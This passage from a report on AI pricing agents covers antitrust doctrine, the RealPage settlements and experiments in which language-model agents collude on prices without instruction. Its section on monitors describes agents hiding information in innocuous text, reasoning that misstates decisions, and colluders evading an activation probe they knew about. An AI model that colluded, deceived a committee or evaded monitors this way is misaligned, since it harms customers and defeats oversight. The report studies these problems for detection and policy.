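A direct test would use a market where agents can give secret discounts and demand varies at random, because sales reports matter most there. Some agents would exchange no data, while others would receive their rivals' sales immediately, after a delay, or only as an average. The shared data should contain only numbers, so that agents could not use it to send proposals. Researchers could then force one agent to give a secret discount and see whether the others retaliate. If retaliation were as severe with delayed or averaged data as with immediate data, requiring delays or averaging would not be enough to protect customers.

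## Shared pricing software and shared AI models

Even if the lamp shops are not allowed to send each other their sales figures, each can send them to a company that sells pricing software. The shops have no contact and never see each other's figures, but the company's program uses both sets to advise each shop what to charge. The company is a common intermediary, meaning a third party, program or model that several competitors use and through which their conduct can become aligned.

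Competitors can share an intermediary in at least four ways, and a rule that stops one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Route | What the lamp shops do | Why their prices may align |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled confidential data | Both give private sales and discounts to one supplier | The software uses one shop's secrets to advise the other |
| Delegated pricing | Both let one supplier set their prices | The supplier has little reason to make its own clients undercut each other |
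| Common algorithm, public data | Both use one program that reads only posted prices | The program responds to the same news in the same way for both |
| Same underlying model | Each builds its own agent on one company's language model | The agents may start at the same price and react alike |

### What the competitors must know about each other

Lawyers call a conspiracy that runs through an intermediary "hub-and-spoke". The supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. Each shop's licence is an agreement between a buyer and a seller, which US courts usually judge by its effects. To treat the two shops as price fixers, a court has to find that they also agreed with each other, a connection lawyers call the rim.

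*Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 cinema case, is still the main American example of a rim that formed without direct contact. Interstate dominated first-run cinemas in several Texas cities. It wrote to eight film distributors, telling them to stop later-run cinemas from showing the distributors' best films for less than 25 cents or as half of a double bill. A distributor that complied alone risked losing the later-run cinemas' business, but all eight stood to gain if they all complied. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from their compliance because each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand.

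Without that knowledge, there may be no rim. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a criminal case, one broker had arranged fraudulent loans for many people, most of whom had nothing to do with each other. The Supreme Court found several separate conspiracies because the borrowers had only the broker in common. Two shops that license the same program are in a similar position if neither knows or cares what the other uses.

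The European Court of Justice addressed the same question in *Eturas*, where the invitation came through software. In 2009 the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the system to apply it. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra steps. The Court ruled in 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about the cap. A national court could presume knowledge if other evidence supported it, as long as the agency had a fair chance to rebut the presumption. An agency that knew could escape liability by objecting clearly to the administrator, reporting the cap to the authorities, or systematically giving larger discounts.

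Suppose a software supplier emails both lamp shops: "Our program protects margins best when every shop in town follows it, and your competitor has just signed up." A shop that then subscribes and follows the program looks much like the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. If the email had promised only better forecasts of demand, little would connect the two shops. The supplier can also be liable under European law, since the Court held in *AC-Treuhand* (2015) that a consultancy was liable for helping to run a cartel in a market where it did not trade.

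### RealPage and pooled rental data

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents. The federal government and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) gives the government's account of how two of the company's products worked. They collected confidential records from the systems landlords used to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trained its models of supply and demand on these records. When a landlord wanted a price for an apartment, the software also drew on current records from competing buildings.

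The government also objected to the software's design. Rules known as guardrails could override the model's answer. One stopped the software from recommending a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but the software could go above the matching ceiling. Another raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. The complaint alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents.

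RealPage denied any wrongdoing and settled in November 2025, so no court decided whether these allegations were true. The settlement's main limits distinguish between RealPage training its models and the software using them to produce a rent.

| Subject | Main limits on RealPage |
|---|---|
| Live data | To recommend a rent, the software may use the owner's own records and public information, but not competitors' confidential records |
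| Training data | Confidential records must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force |
| Geography | The three existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and any new model trained on confidential data must be national |
| Software features | Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation and must choose their own settings for accepting one automatically; limits on price cuts must match limits on increases |
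| Meetings | RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies with landlords, or trends based on confidential data, or help them do so |

As an exception, an owner whose building has less than two years of records, and who has no comparable building, may borrow records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. Competing owners cannot borrow the same records or share the artificial demand curves that RealPage creates for new buildings, even though it makes these without confidential data. RealPage may train only one model on rents, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, the government may inspect the software's code, and the judgment lasts up to seven years.

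These terms deal thoroughly with pooled data. A model without access to current leases cannot reveal to one landlord that another is secretly offering a free month, and a model with only state-level location data cannot track how rents move in one part of Dallas. The terms do much less about a common algorithm. Hundreds of landlords may still run the same program on the same advertised rents, and only the ban on shared artificial curves directly addresses that.

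In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a company that manages apartment buildings for many owners. A manager like this can be a hub, because it may set rents for owners who compete with each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge's own software from combining confidential data from different owners to set a rent. It would also bar training the software on their combined rents or occupancy rates, however old the figures are, which is stricter than the rule for RealPage. Finally, Willow Bridge could not agree with other owners or managers, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. This term addresses the missing rim by forbidding competitors to choose a common hub together.

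The RealPage litigation continues. In May, MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported that a court had approved the company's deal, although the headline called the approval final and the summary called it preliminary. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that other states argue the federal deal does not affect their own claims. A Tennessee judge has given final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*; Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The same court ruled that five attorneys general could still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District of Columbia's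 case was due to go to a jury in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

A supplier can also pool data without recommending a price. CoStar collects occupancy and room rates from hotels and shows each hotel how it compares with the average of a group of competitors. The CMA has opened an investigation into hotel chains and CoStar, which does not mean it has found a breach. As with any other exchange of data, the case raises questions about how old the figures are and how much they are aggregated.

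### Whether the software raised rents

Higher rents after a landlord adopts pricing software do not prove coordination, because the landlord may have been charging too little before. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) tried to separate the two explanations by identifying which US property managers had adopted pricing software and matching this to rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019.

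Calder-Wang and Kim first found that buildings using the software raised rents more than their neighbours when the local market was strong, but cut them more when it was weak. A landlord who cuts rents in a slump fills apartments that would otherwise stand empty, which is good for tenants as well. But rents were higher in areas where more buildings used the software, even at buildings that did not use it. They then compared two models of the market. In one, each landlord maximised its own profit, and in the other, landlords with the same software took some account of each other's profits. The second model fitted the data better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of around 4.2 million apartments.

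The estimate depends on a model of what tenants will pay, and the researchers could not see inside the software. Landlords also chose whether to adopt it, so the buildings that did may have differed in other ways. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost much higher in December 2024, at about $70 a month for each affected apartment. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Even the lower figure comes to about $105 million a month across 4.2 million apartments, so $360 million in settlements would cover less than four months of the added rent.

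Software that adjusts prices to changes in demand can harm customers even without coordination. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models an outside developer that sells such software and designs it to earn as much as possible from the firms that buy it. In the model, the software doesn't reduce competition, but it makes prices more sensitive to demand. Customers lose and the firms' total profit rises, and both effects are larger when the firms' products are close substitutes.

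Pricing software can make shoppers worse off even if the average posted price stays the same, because it charges the most when the most people want to buy. Suppose a shop charges $15 every day, selling 70 lamps on busy days and 30 on quiet ones. Software then raises the price to $16 on busy days, when the shop now sells 60, and lowers it to $14 on quiet days, when it now sells 40. The average posted price is still $15, but the average shopper now pays $15.20. So a company that defends its pricing software by showing that prices fall in slumps has not shown that shoppers are better off.

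### When one supplier sets both prices

Because Harrington's developer has to sell to each firm separately, it does not raise the general level of prices. A program that keeps prices high to every seller's benefit is hard to sell this way, since a firm that refuses it benefits most. In the lamp market, suppose a supplier offers a program that always charges $20. If one shop installs it, the other earns $500 a day by installing it too, but $999 by staying out and charging $19.99, so nobody would buy the program.

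The supplier could get around this by promising each shop that the other is also bound, charging a penalty for overriding the program, or taking control of both prices. These terms make sense mainly if each shop expects the other to accept them, so they are the kind of evidence the Supreme Court relied on in *Interstate Circuit*. They are also easy to look for in a contract. Their absence is less conclusive, because the supplier could instead sell a program that punishes price cuts, which a shop might buy whether or not its rival did.

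Full delegation is the most dangerous of the four routes. If one program sets both lamp prices to maximize its clients' combined profit, it will charge $20 without any need for the sellers to negotiate or monitor each other. Hovenkamp's argument that sellers can form a cartel by each promising to follow a supplier's prices fits this case. The RealPage settlement instead keeps each landlord free to refuse a recommendation. That freedom matters less if nobody uses it, and an agent instructed to follow the software will accept every recommendation even without a penalty or an incentive. A company that wants to show it makes its own decisions should be able to point to recommendations its agent rejected.

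### A common algorithm that uses only public data

*Gibson v. Cendyn* concerned Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed the same pricing software. Guests claimed that this had raised room prices. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over about a decade, none of them had to accept its recommendations, and the guests had not plausibly alleged that it used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

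On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other and argued instead that the licences, taken together, restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in August 2025. The court reasoned that a hotel that bought a licence could still set its own prices, and that the licence did not limit its competition with other hotels.

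The renters' case against RealPage had survived the same early stage in December 2023. The judge emphasized that each landlord gave RealPage its own confidential data, knowing that RealPage required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. A landlord that lets rivals benefit from its confidential data presumably expects something in return, so the pooled data was evidence of the rim, an agreement among the landlords. The Las Vegas hotels had not pooled confidential data. Under current federal law, two lamp shops can therefore buy the same program and let it read posted prices, provided they do not agree with each other to do so.

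California responded to this kind of case with AB 325, a statute in force since January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data, whether or not the data is confidential, to influence prices. The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price, even without proof of a conspiracy, but it does not define coercion. It also makes it easier to bring a case in California's courts, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The lamp shops' program would remain lawful in California if the shops had not agreed with each other and the supplier had not pressed anyone to follow it.

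New York went further, though only for housing. According to Multifamily Dive, it was the first state to ban the use of pricing algorithms to set residential rents. The ban took effect in December 2025. Newsday reports that it covers software that advises landlords on rents, occupancy or lease terms, if the software performs a "coordinating function" by gathering and processing information from more than one landlord. The ban applies even if that information is public, and a landlord could apparently violate it without making any agreement with a competitor.

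RealPage sued, arguing that the state was banning advice (Perlman, 2026, *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*). The attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, and that landlords' use of the recommendations creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement (summarised in MLex, 2026, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*). On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision that bars landlords from setting rents based on such recommendations. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software produces them (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*). The state therefore has to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its goals.

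The judge called the decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The attorney general has since asked her to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has urged her not to (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The rest of the law is still in force.

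Because of the ruling, it matters whether a rule restricts the data the software uses or the advice it gives. A ban on using competitors' confidential records may be easier to justify because it would leave a supplier free to recommend rents on any other basis, though no court has decided that. It is also unclear how the ruling would apply to an agent that sets the rent itself. Such an agent advises nobody, so the case for treating its output as speech may be weaker.

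### Agents built on the same model

Two shops that don't share a pricing product may still use agents that run on a language model from the same company, even if each shop writes its own instructions and keeps its own records. Copies of the same model may arrive at the same price and easily predict each other's reactions.

Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* shows how strong the first of these effects can be. The experiment used the market from Calvano's study with four sellers instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to $1.33 and raises the monopoly price to $2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. All were told briefly to maximise long-run profit, saw the last 20 periods of prices, and could not communicate. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly $3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly $2.50, in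 all 220 cases for each model, so two sellers using the same one of these models would have started at the same price without any contact.

Agents may agree on a first price that is not very profitable. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stayed at $3.00 to the end. The agents described this as stable cooperation, although each earned less than half of what it would have made by competing. In most of the other Gemini markets, prices fell and settled near the monopoly level.

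Lee ran every combination below 20 times, for 200 periods each. The figures are averages over the last 50 periods.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Claude only | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek only | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT only | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
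| Two Gemini, two GPT | $2.06 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | $1.55 | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $1.55 | −0.11 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

Sharing a model did not reliably produce collusion. Four DeepSeek agents stayed close to the competitive price in half of their markets. Four GPT agents usually drifted far above the monopoly price and never settled, which hurt both sellers and customers. Using different models did not reliably prevent collusion either, since the most profitable combination was Gemini with Claude. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and stopped cutting them after about 30 periods, while they were still high. Claude agents had also mostly stopped reacting by then, so prices stayed high.

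How a model behaves therefore seems to matter more than whether the sellers share it. Across all the markets, Lee found that average Δ did not differ significantly between those with one model (0.40) and those with several (0.31). In a 2026 study that Lee reviews, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. They also found broadly similar collusion in same-model and mixed pairs.

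But Δ again understates the harm to customers where prices exceed the monopoly level. The prices in the table average $2.08 for markets with one model, $1.77 for those with two and $1.41 for the market with all four. Each model has equal weight in all three averages, so the comparison is fair, and it makes diversity look much more helpful than Δ does. But most of the drop from one model to two comes from pairing GPT with other models. Without GPT, the averages for one and two models are $1.90 and $1.82. The low price with all four models is more encouraging, although it comes from one combination of cheap models and one set of instructions.

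### Differences in goals, data and method

Companies that use the same model may still give it different goals or information. Keppo, Li and colleagues changed these one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They had two agents compete in Calvano's original market, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Their main agents ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. They repeated some tests on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

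| The two sellers | DeepSeek price | GPT-5 mini price |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one told to care only about current profit | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | $1.78 | not tested |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | $1.51 | not tested |
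| One language model, one Q-learning agent that is still learning | $1.58 | not tested |

With DeepSeek, a difference in patience or data between the agents brought prices more than halfway down to the competitive level. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled at $1.60 and did not follow its rival's attempts to lead it to a higher price, so the rival gave up and undercut it at $1.55. In Melbourne, by contrast, petrol prices rose after Coles lost its view of its rivals' prices. Coles's managers could reason about how rivals would respond to a firm that was slow to change its prices, whereas the agent just kept its price the same.

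With GPT-5 mini, the same differences lowered prices but left them above the monopoly level. A regulator that relied on such differences could therefore see prices fall clearly and still have a market no better for customers than a cartel.

The Q-learning agents had learned to set prices against copies of themselves before they competed with a language model. The language-model agent tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning agent kept changing its own, and their prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The table lists the lower of the two sellers' final prices for these pairs, so the average customer paid somewhat more. The pattern is similar to that in German petrol stations, where margins rose only after both local competitors had adopted pricing software.

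The two DeepSeek models, which differed in size, took more than twice as long to settle on a price as identical models did, but the price was almost the same. A rule that counted these models from the same family as different would therefore have had little effect on the price.

Keppo and colleagues report that adding sellers weakens collusion. Three agents raised prices to $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Four raised them to $1.63, and five never settled, with a lowest final price of about $1.51. The competitive price in this market falls as sellers join, from $1.47 for two sellers to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The five agents were therefore still charging at least 15% more than the competitive price. Their result looks almost competitive in the paper because it compares all of these prices with the competitive price for two sellers.

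### Whether a model supplier is a hub

A company that sells a general-purpose model is a hub in the ordinary sense, because many competitors depend on it, but it fits the legal doctrine much less easily. It does not invite the lamp shops to follow a common plan, and neither shop can infer what the other has promised from knowing that they use the same model. Each shop sets its agent's goal and decides what the agent may read. If no client's data reach another client, the shops have not given up anything that would suggest an exchange, and under *Gibson v. Cendyn* there would probably be no liability.

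The position changes if client data leak into the model. A supplier might train the next version on its clients' conversations, including one shop's plans for discounts, or keep a shared memory that all its agents can search. Either would recreate pooled data, perhaps unintentionally. The RealPage settlement distinguishes between live data and training data, and AI suppliers should too. They should never let one client's confidential prices reach a competitor's agent while it works, and should train on those prices only if they are old and mixed with data from many other firms.

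The proposed Willow Bridge settlement shows how such a rule might apply to a general-purpose model. It covers any software or service that recommends rents, but exempts general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel. A language model that recommends rents would seem to be covered. Willow Bridge would then need the model's supplier to certify that it met one of two standards. One bans any training on other owners' confidential data, while the other, taken from the RealPage settlement, allows some training on older records. A supplier whose model was trained on much of the internet and on customer conversations might struggle to certify either. The requirement would give that supplier a reason to keep better records.

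Advertising can also turn a supplier into a hub. A company that offers its model as a way to "keep local prices firm" invites its clients to expect restraint from each other. If a company learns from its own tests that a model fixes prices, then sells it for pricing without a warning, it has not organised a conspiracy, but it could find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the result.

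The supplier of an AI model can change how thousands of sellers behave at once. Anthropic's Opus 5 joined cartels in all of its vending-machine contests, while its successor joined none. If all sellers using Opus 5 had switched to its successor, many cartels could have ended without an authority finding any of them. A bad update could instead cause many sellers to start colluding, so suppliers should test for collusion before each release, in markets where the model competes against copies of itself and other companies' models.

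### Whether to require different models

Requiring competitors to use different models would have helped customers on average in Lee's markets. But it would also have raised the average price from $1.91 to $2.08 by turning a market of four Claude agents into one with two Gemini agents. A regulator would have to know in advance which combinations of models help customers, and the answer may change whenever a supplier releases a new version.

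Such a rule would be hard to apply. Two lamp shops could comply by choosing two sizes of the same model, or two products that different companies built on it. Ten shops in one town may not find ten suitable models, and some would have to accept a worse one. The rule would also not cover the instructions and price histories, which made the same model compete or collude in Bichler's experiments. Giving the shops' models different goals may help customers more than requiring different models.

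Instructing models not to collude looks easier, but the results are mixed. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-5 mini, prices for identical, patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. In a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a similar instruction did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Prices near cost also may not last if they drive sellers out of the market.

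Protecting the differences that arise anyway is easier to justify. An authority can forbid competitors to agree on a supplier, as the Willow Bridge settlement would, and can stop suppliers from offering a discount to a shop that recruits its rival. When two competitors merge, it can ask whether the deal would put most of a local market's prices under one program with one goal. Each shop would still be free to pick its own model, and its rival would have to learn the price it set from the posted price.

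## What monitors can and cannot detect

Even with limits on shared data and software, many agents will be able to write to each other, often for good reasons. A company or an authority can monitor a channel instead of closing it, so that useful messages still get through. But monitoring protects customers only if it catches most collusion, and it is practical only if it rarely flags honest agents.

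A monitor can read four kinds of record, and each calls for different evidence.

| What the monitor reads | What would count as evidence of collusion | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A proposal, followed by a reply or action that accepts it | Agents can agree without saying so, or agree and do nothing |
| Written reasoning | A plan that relies on a shared understanding with a rival | A lawful seller also anticipates its rivals |
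| Activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes) | A pattern that appears when an agent decides to collude, and not when it only hears of a plan | The pattern may reflect something else, such as the agent's instructions |
| Market outcomes | Prices or bids that independent sellers would be unlikely to produce | Demand, costs or weak competition may explain them |

Each lamp shop can read its own agent's messages and perhaps its reasoning. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model usually lacks. A competition authority can see posted prices but has to obtain everything else.

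### Messages

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads a conversation and scores it. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and had a model score their messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They compared these scores with a separate measure of whether the pair did better than their teammates.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage grew with 15 of the 19 models tested, and the collusion score rose by at least a point with 15. Without that instruction, the advantage grew with 11 models, but the score rose that much with only two. Nakamura and colleagues see this as a sign of hidden collusion. But about half the models would show an increase by chance, so 11 of 19 is weak evidence. The scores also did not predict harm well, because models with more suspicious messages did not tend to gain a larger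 advantage.

Agents sometimes collude while leaving almost no written evidence for a monitor to read. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where agents colluded without instructions to do so and put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Agents can also hide information in text that looks innocuous, as the CMA points out, so a clean transcript does not prove that they exchanged no hidden information.

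Even an open proposal to collude may not have affected what the agents did. Rose and colleagues first define collusion so that a message must have caused the harmful action. Because a monitor usually can't rerun events without the message, they then drop this requirement and count communication followed by harmful action as collusion. Under this looser definition, a monitor could flag two lamp-selling agents that discussed a delivery and then charged $20, even if they would have charged $20 anyway.

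### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a pricing agent may explain why it did not undercut a rival. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied whether this written reasoning helps detect collusion. They tested nine models in the market Calvano's team had used. Each seller competed for 300 rounds against one or two copies of the same model. Before choosing a price, it saw its own total profit and every seller's last price, and had to reason step by step. Some sellers were told only to maximise long-run profit, while others were also told that a lower price might increase sales.

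Reasoning is faithful if it matches what really drives the agent's decisions. Lee and Park measured this in two ways:

- **Factors.** Another language model listed the causes and effects that the agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its sales. Statistical tests then looked for the same links in the recorded prices, sales and profits, by checking whether past values of one helped to predict another. A score of 1 means that the two sets of links match.
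- **Intent.** The researchers sorted both the agent's words and its prices into competitive, cooperative and neutral. A price below the rival's last price counted as competitive, one above it as cooperative, and one close to it as neutral. A gap of 0 means that words and prices had the same mix.

The table shows six of the nine models. The faithfulness scores come from the markets with two sellers.

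| Model | Δ, two sellers | Δ, three sellers | Factor match | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of the factors behind its prices, yet it captured more than half of the extra profit available from collusion. Across all nine models, the relationship between the accuracy of a model's account and the share of that profit it captured was weak enough to be due to chance.

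Truthful reasoning can fail to reveal collusion because it explains how an agent decided, not whether the decision harms customers. Suppose an agent that sets lamp prices writes, "If I cut my price, my rival will follow and we'll both earn less, so I'll stay at $20." If that is its real reason, a monitor that checks for false reasoning will find nothing wrong. The sentence doesn't reveal an agreement either, because a shopkeeper can lawfully think the same thing.

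The measures also miss some collusion. Two agents that both charge the monopoly price in every round count as neutral, because neither prices above or below the other. The statistical tests work only when prices change. In a representative market with three sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, so its low factor score may reflect stable prices as much as inaccurate reasoning.

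The paper's subtitle says that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, but the experiment did not establish this. Lee and Park tested whether faithfulness was related to collusion, not how often a reader of the reasoning would have spotted it. They accept that a regulator could tell from the Claude models' reasoning alone that they were coordinating. None of the six open models used cooperative language, and five earned less than competitive profits, so even a simple search for such language might have found some of the worst cases. The results support the paper's more modest conclusion that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough by itself.

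An agent's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it makes decisions. Lee and Park cite research in which reasoning models that used hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. They suggest showing an agent hypothetical moves by a competitor and checking whether it acts as its reasoning implies. This would catch an agent that writes about price wars but never retaliates, unless the agent recognises the test.

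### Internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Researchers often report its performance as AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees in which two of four agents colluded, then tested them on a different task. The best method reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with each of four models.

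Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested what such probes detect. In their main task, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option, and colluders tried to get the other chosen. In one case, a committee had to decide whether to fix security flaws in voting software before an election or trust the vendor's assurances. Two members privately agreed to play down the flaws, and one then did so in public in what sounded like an independent technical opinion.

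There were 1,000 collusion attempts, of which 412 succeeded. The colluders had a secret instruction and, if there was more than one of them, a private channel. The monitor could read public messages and activations, but not the instruction or the channel. For comparison, the researchers ran 1,900 honest episodes, many of which resembled collusion in some way:

| Honest group | Episodes | What happened |
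|---|---|---|
| Ordinary committees | 700 | No member had a special instruction |
| Private but innocent coordination | 600 | Some members compared notes in private to make sure the committee overlooked no evidence |
| Refused invitations | 300 | Some members got the colluders' instruction and invitation, plus a note that they had decided against it, and refused in private |
| Open pressure | 300 | A member openly preferred the colluders' option, or the chair favoured it on cost |

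These comparisons exposed three pitfalls in earlier tests of monitors. The simplest is that a monitor may score well by looking at the outcome of the vote. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Two language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, when there was still time to intervene.

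A monitor may also detect that an agent was told to collude, rather than that it decided to obey. A probe trained by the published method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused (it scored 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of agents that had refused and 76% of innocent coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary members. They then trained a new probe with refusals among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (1.00), but its score fell to 0.61 when they deleted the instruction and private messages from the text the model was processing.

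Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so a probe may do better only because the public messages contained little evidence. To estimate how much a reader could learn from those messages, Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that knew every member's public position in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper limit, but one of their language-model judges caught 25% from the same conversations, so wording or tone must reveal something that positions do not.

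The following rates are for monitors that had to decide before the vote, with a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes.

| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Two language-model judges | 10% and 25% |
| Classifier that counts words | 20% |
| Probe trained with refusals as honest examples | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

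For the last probe, the researchers gave all the agents the same collusive instruction and let them choose whether to follow it, so the probe could not use the instruction's presence to tell colluders from refusers. It still distinguished them after the researchers deleted the instruction (0.73), so activations contain some information about the decision. Its worst false alarms were for agents that were coordinating innocently, which a company would not want to stop.

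The 86% rate also depends on conditions that may not last. With a different method of combining agents' scores, the same probe caught 87% of attempts, but this fell to 55% when the agents knew about the monitor and the colluders were instructed to evade it. When the researchers moved the probe between the committee task and a code-review task, a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest episodes flagged 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other.

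A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the company hasn't seen the instruction, for example when someone has hidden one in a web page that an agent reads. It may be much less useful for pricing agents, which often collude without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on another team's recordings of agents that had colluded openly and without instructions. The probe did no better than guessing, while a classifier that counted words scored 0.89.

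### How many alarms are correct

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm if collusion is rare. Suppose a company's agents hold 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are collusive. The monitor catches 90% of the collusive conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. It flags 18 collusive conversations and 49 innocent ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct.

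At the committee study's best rates, 86% caught and 1% wrongly flagged, about 64% of flags would be correct. If the false-alarm rate rose to 4%, as it did when the probe was used on a different task, only about 30% would be.

Such a monitor can still save a lot of work. A person who checks the flags in the original example reads 67 conversations instead of 1,000 and finds 18 of the 20 cases of collusion. But if every flag automatically shut down an agent, the company would interrupt 49 innocent conversations to stop 18 collusive ones. A second monitor would help only if it made different mistakes, because two monitors that both react to private coordination would flag many of the same innocent agents.

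### Screening market outcomes

Outcome screening checks prices or bids for statistical signs of collusion. It can work even when the authority has no access to the agents' messages, or when the agents exchanged none. The CMA is screening for algorithmic collusion and uses the results alongside legal and economic analysis.

Screening has worked best on bid rigging. Cartel members no longer base their bids only on their own costs, which usually changes the spread of bids for a contract. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) trained a neural network to recognise these changes. The network linked contracts that had attracted nearly the same bidders, so that a repeated pattern carried more weight than a single odd auction. When trained on some markets and tested on others, it averaged 84% accuracy across 12 markets.

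The network performed poorly on the US milk market, where collusion had little effect on the spread of bids. Cartels are also harder to detect when they don't include every bidder. Imhof and colleagues cite earlier methods whose accuracy fell from 84% to 61–77% in such cases. The network was trained on human cartels confirmed by courts, so it may miss AI agents that collude in different ways.

Prices are harder to interpret because demand and capacity also affect them. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that price changes from these causes are difficult to distinguish from strategic pricing.

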